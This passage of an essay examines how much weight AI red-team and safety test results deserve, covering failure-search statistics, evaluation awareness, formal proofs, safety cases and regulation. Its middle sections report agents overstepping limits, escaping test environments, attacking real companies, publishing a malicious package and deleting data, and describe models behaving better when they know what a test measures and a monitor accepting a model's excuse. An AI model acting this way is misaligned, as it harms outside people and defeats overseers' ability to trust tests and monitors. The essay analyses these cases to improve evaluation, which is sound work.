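A random search finds common failures first, and the failures that remain are rarer and take longer to find. Suppose a red team finds new failures after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours, then nothing for two days. The team might reasonably think it has finished, but if the pattern continues, it will find the next failure at hour 128, 16 hours later.

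Böhme and Falk studied software, and AI models may differ. An attacking model that learns from its attempts might slow down less than a fuzzer does. However, the same pattern helps anyone who can search more efficiently. A new attacking model that is 1,000 times as efficient could quickly find about ten failures that the developer had stopped looking for.

### Tests that turned out to be real

The strongest challenge to the third premise, that an agent will behave in use as it did in tests, came in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) lists several incidents from that summer in which models did real damage during tests or escaped from their test environments. OpenAI's agents broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic and Meta also reported escapes.

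Anthropic's four incidents are the best documented. Each took place in a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target, downloaded its users' data and deleted a record. An internal research model concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It stopped when it identified its mistake, but it continued in most reruns from the same point. An early version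 of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its impossible task, but another configuration error prevented it from doing so. It then broke into a third party's machine.

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. By September it had withdrawn that explanation, after its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked about as much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

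Opus 4.7 responded instead to evidence about permission. It already recognised the company as real and assumed that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part. In reruns of the original situation, it acted against the company about 69 percent of the time. Adding a record showing that the business was years old left the rate almost unchanged at 67 percent. A banner forbidding access lowered it to 23 percent, and a firm note from the operator lowered it to zero. A tester who varied only how real the target looked would have missed the effect of permission.

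Anthropic writes that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The audits may have been accurate for the situations they covered, but Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that had mixed signs of simulation and reality and no solution within the rules. Nobody had thought of that situation until it happened.

The company has since added such an exercise. In 150 runs with each model, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent, Claude Opus 5 in 31 percent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent. These figures are also hard to interpret, because in every harmful run the model had expressed the belief, correctly this time, that something in the exercise was fake. An automated auditor was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use.

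*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the UK investigation of a separate incident, gives good reasons not to dismiss bad behaviour in a simulation when the model says it knows nobody will be hurt. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that people were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that real people would suffer. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment whatever the model writes about simulations.

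That incident took place at AISI in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose, not through a configuration error. It wanted them to have the tools a real attacker has, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Afterwards, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring runs as they happened.

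AISI's choice illustrates a conflict between safe and realistic testing, which better engineering can reduce but probably not remove. A sealed test environment protects outsiders but makes it easier for a model to tell that it is being tested. Access to the real world makes the results more predictive of real use, but it also means that the model's failures can harm people outside the test.

### What the model thinks the test is for

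Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, is becoming more common. According to cheema, it appeared to shape a choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from between 32 and 36 percent for three other recent Claude models.

Telling a model that it is being tested can change its behaviour substantially. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a test that offered an easy way to cheat. With one added line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took only a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

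Safety tests can understate, as well as overstate, how safely a model behaves in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured shifted success rates substantially, and naming a wrong objective shifted them substantially in the opposite direction.

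The two findings are consistent, because peralice's added line told the model both that it was taking a benchmark and what the benchmark measured. They also make test results hard to correct. Developers can't just subtract a fixed amount, such as 20 percent, when whether a test makes a model look better or worse depends on what the model guesses about it. They have to compare each test with real use.

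OpenAI has started to track this gap. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, propose using real conversations alongside invented prompts, which can be narrow, unrepresentative or easy to recognise as tests. Real conversations solve much of the realism problem, but they seldom include rare disasters and can't include attacks that nobody has invented yet.

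A test is also more convincing if it catches a model that ought to fail. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, and none of its released models attacked in any version of the test. On its own, this could mean the simulation was too obvious or too difficult. But Anthropic ran the test on a version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks, and this model carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs. The clean results are therefore some evidence against failures in the released models, at least failures with a similar cause.

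### Proof instead of search

Schell proposed proving that a kind of flaw is absent, as an alternative to endless attack. For decades this took too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it found.

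To rely on a proof of this kind, people must be able to trust the statement it proves and the program that checks it, but they need not trust whoever wrote it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that a language model can make any number of mistakes, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that people have verified separately. A judging model in a red-team test offers no such protection, because an attacker's output can mislead it.

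One of the October proofs shows that certain single-threaded test programs, built from a library for RISC-V processors, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. There are more than 10²⁴⁰ possible 100-byte inputs, too many for any search to try, but the proof covers them all. It also holds against an attacker who chooses the worst input, a case where the rule of three does not help.

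As stated, the proof does not cover larger inputs, multithreaded programs, or every other program someone might build from the library. It does not show that the library computes the right answers, and it assumes that the processor behaves as modeled.

Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that AI could make such proofs cheap enough to replace the race to patch the next vulnerability. Galois works in formal verification and would benefit if customers agreed, but the 123 libraries make its argument stronger than it would have been a year earlier. For ordinary software, automated proof may be a better use of a capable model than searching longer for vulnerabilities.

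It is hard to prove that an AI agent is safe because "behaves safely" has no specification as exact as "no read outside the list", which a checker can apply to every step of a program. In the incident with Opus 4.7, the key question was whether the company had agreed to take part in an exercise, and that arrangement between people appears nowhere in the computer's memory. Deception depends on what a listener will believe, and harm depends on consequences that may come weeks later. If a formal definition of safety left such things out, a valid proof could show that an agent met the definition even though the agent was still dangerous.

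Developers can prove properties of the software around an agent. The library could route all outgoing mail through a small program that allows messages only to registered visitors, and prove that the agent has no other way to send mail. This program, another example of Anderson's reference monitor, would stop the agent from emailing the password to a stranger, whatever instructions the agent had read. But the agent could still send the password to a registered visitor or give that visitor false information.

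Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. A proof of isolation would not have depended on Claude's judgement. But somebody would still have had to configure the real network to match the proof's assumptions, and a misconfiguration caused the incidents.

### Safety cases

Neither search nor proof alone can establish whether a system is safe, so some developers combine evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. The idea comes from industries such as nuclear power and railways. With a safety case, unlike a test score, critics can see which claim a test supports and challenge the inference from one to the other.

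Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has much of this form. One of its main claims is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment running through its behaviour without anyone knowing. Four smaller claims support it, drawing on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to cause misalignment, the training of the models in question, and the alignment assessment. Red-teaming is therefore one part of the argument. Other claims concern the amount of harm that monitoring and other safeguards would prevent if a model did behave badly.

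Combining evidence in this way helps only if the checks can fail independently. Suppose three checks each miss a dangerous model one time in five. If their misses are unrelated, all three will miss it 0.8 percent of the time. If a shared flaw causes them all to miss the same models, that figure rises to 20 percent, and two of the checks add nothing.

The monitor that missed the Mythos 5 incident was part of the monitoring described in the August report. It was meant mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage, so this miss does not refute the report's argument. But the model's reasoning contained an excuse for the attack, and the monitor accepted it, so monitoring is not an independent second check on failures of this kind. The report lists related limitations, including that evaluation awareness may be more widespread than Anthropic believes and that some misalignment may appear only in particular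 contexts.

### What the rules ask for

AI companies themselves set most of the rules that give test results direct consequences. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, notes that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie release and safeguard decisions to thresholds that depend partly on model evaluations. OpenAI requires an alignment evaluation that can block a model before its own staff use it. It also cites internal and external jailbreak tests as evidence that GPT-6 Astra is more robust than its predecessor. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and delayed certain larger runs until it met new security requirements.

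Legal requirements tend to concern the testing process. The European Union's AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing to find and reduce serious risks. It does not set a score that certifies a model as safe. This restraint is sensible given what a clean score can establish. However, a company could meet such a duty with a weak red team unless regulators examine how the team searched.

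In its guidance on evaluations by outside organisations, OpenAI sorts the claims they test into three types: whether a model can plausibly do something, how well safeguards withstand a given attack, and how models compare under the same conditions. None of these is a claim that a model is safe. OpenAI also says evaluators should report what could have distorted their results, such as a model that refused the task or found a shortcut.

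Who judges the evidence also matters. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for its decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. A company that profits from a release can choose which tests to run and when to stop, and outsiders normally see only the results it publishes.

Two pilot projects from November 2026 partly correct this. Transluce, a research organisation, will spend six weeks inside OpenAI assessing how well the company's alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own oversight. Apollo is allowed to publish the conditions and limits of its work, which matters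 because readers can't interpret a clean result without knowing what the evaluators were not allowed to examine.

### How much weight a pass should carry

The best case for relying on red-team evidence is that it comes from testing the actual system, including the parts nobody fully understands. No one can yet predict from a model's weights what it will do with a stranger's email, and no one has a specification to prove that it meets. Red-teaming can stop a bad release, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra, and it can show that an attack which used to take minutes now takes hours. A developer who refused to rely on it would have to release models on less evidence or not release them at all. The bounded claims it supports are also good enough for many uses. If the library's agent can only suggest rooms, and a person can easily correct it, a failure rate below 0.03 percent is lower than the library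 needs.

The case against relying on clean results is that people will use them to support more than they can. Anthropic's audits were among the most extensive in the industry, yet they gave no warning of behaviour that then continued for hours against real targets. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) presents fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing as complementary because each falls short. A clean result is weakest as evidence against the failures that matter most, which are rare, depend on unusual circumstances or need an ingenious attacker. A published pass may also encourage people to give an agent more access, so that any failure the tests missed would do more harm.

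The objection is strongest where a single failure could be catastrophic. Even a million clean trials cannot rule out such a failure with enough confidence, so a developer should rely more on limits that hold whatever the model does, such as isolation or a short list of permitted actions. Where failures are minor and reversible, a developer can reasonably use a red-team result to decide whether to release an agent, as long as the result is reported with the version tested, the source of the inputs, the attackers' tools and time, and a date for repeating the search.
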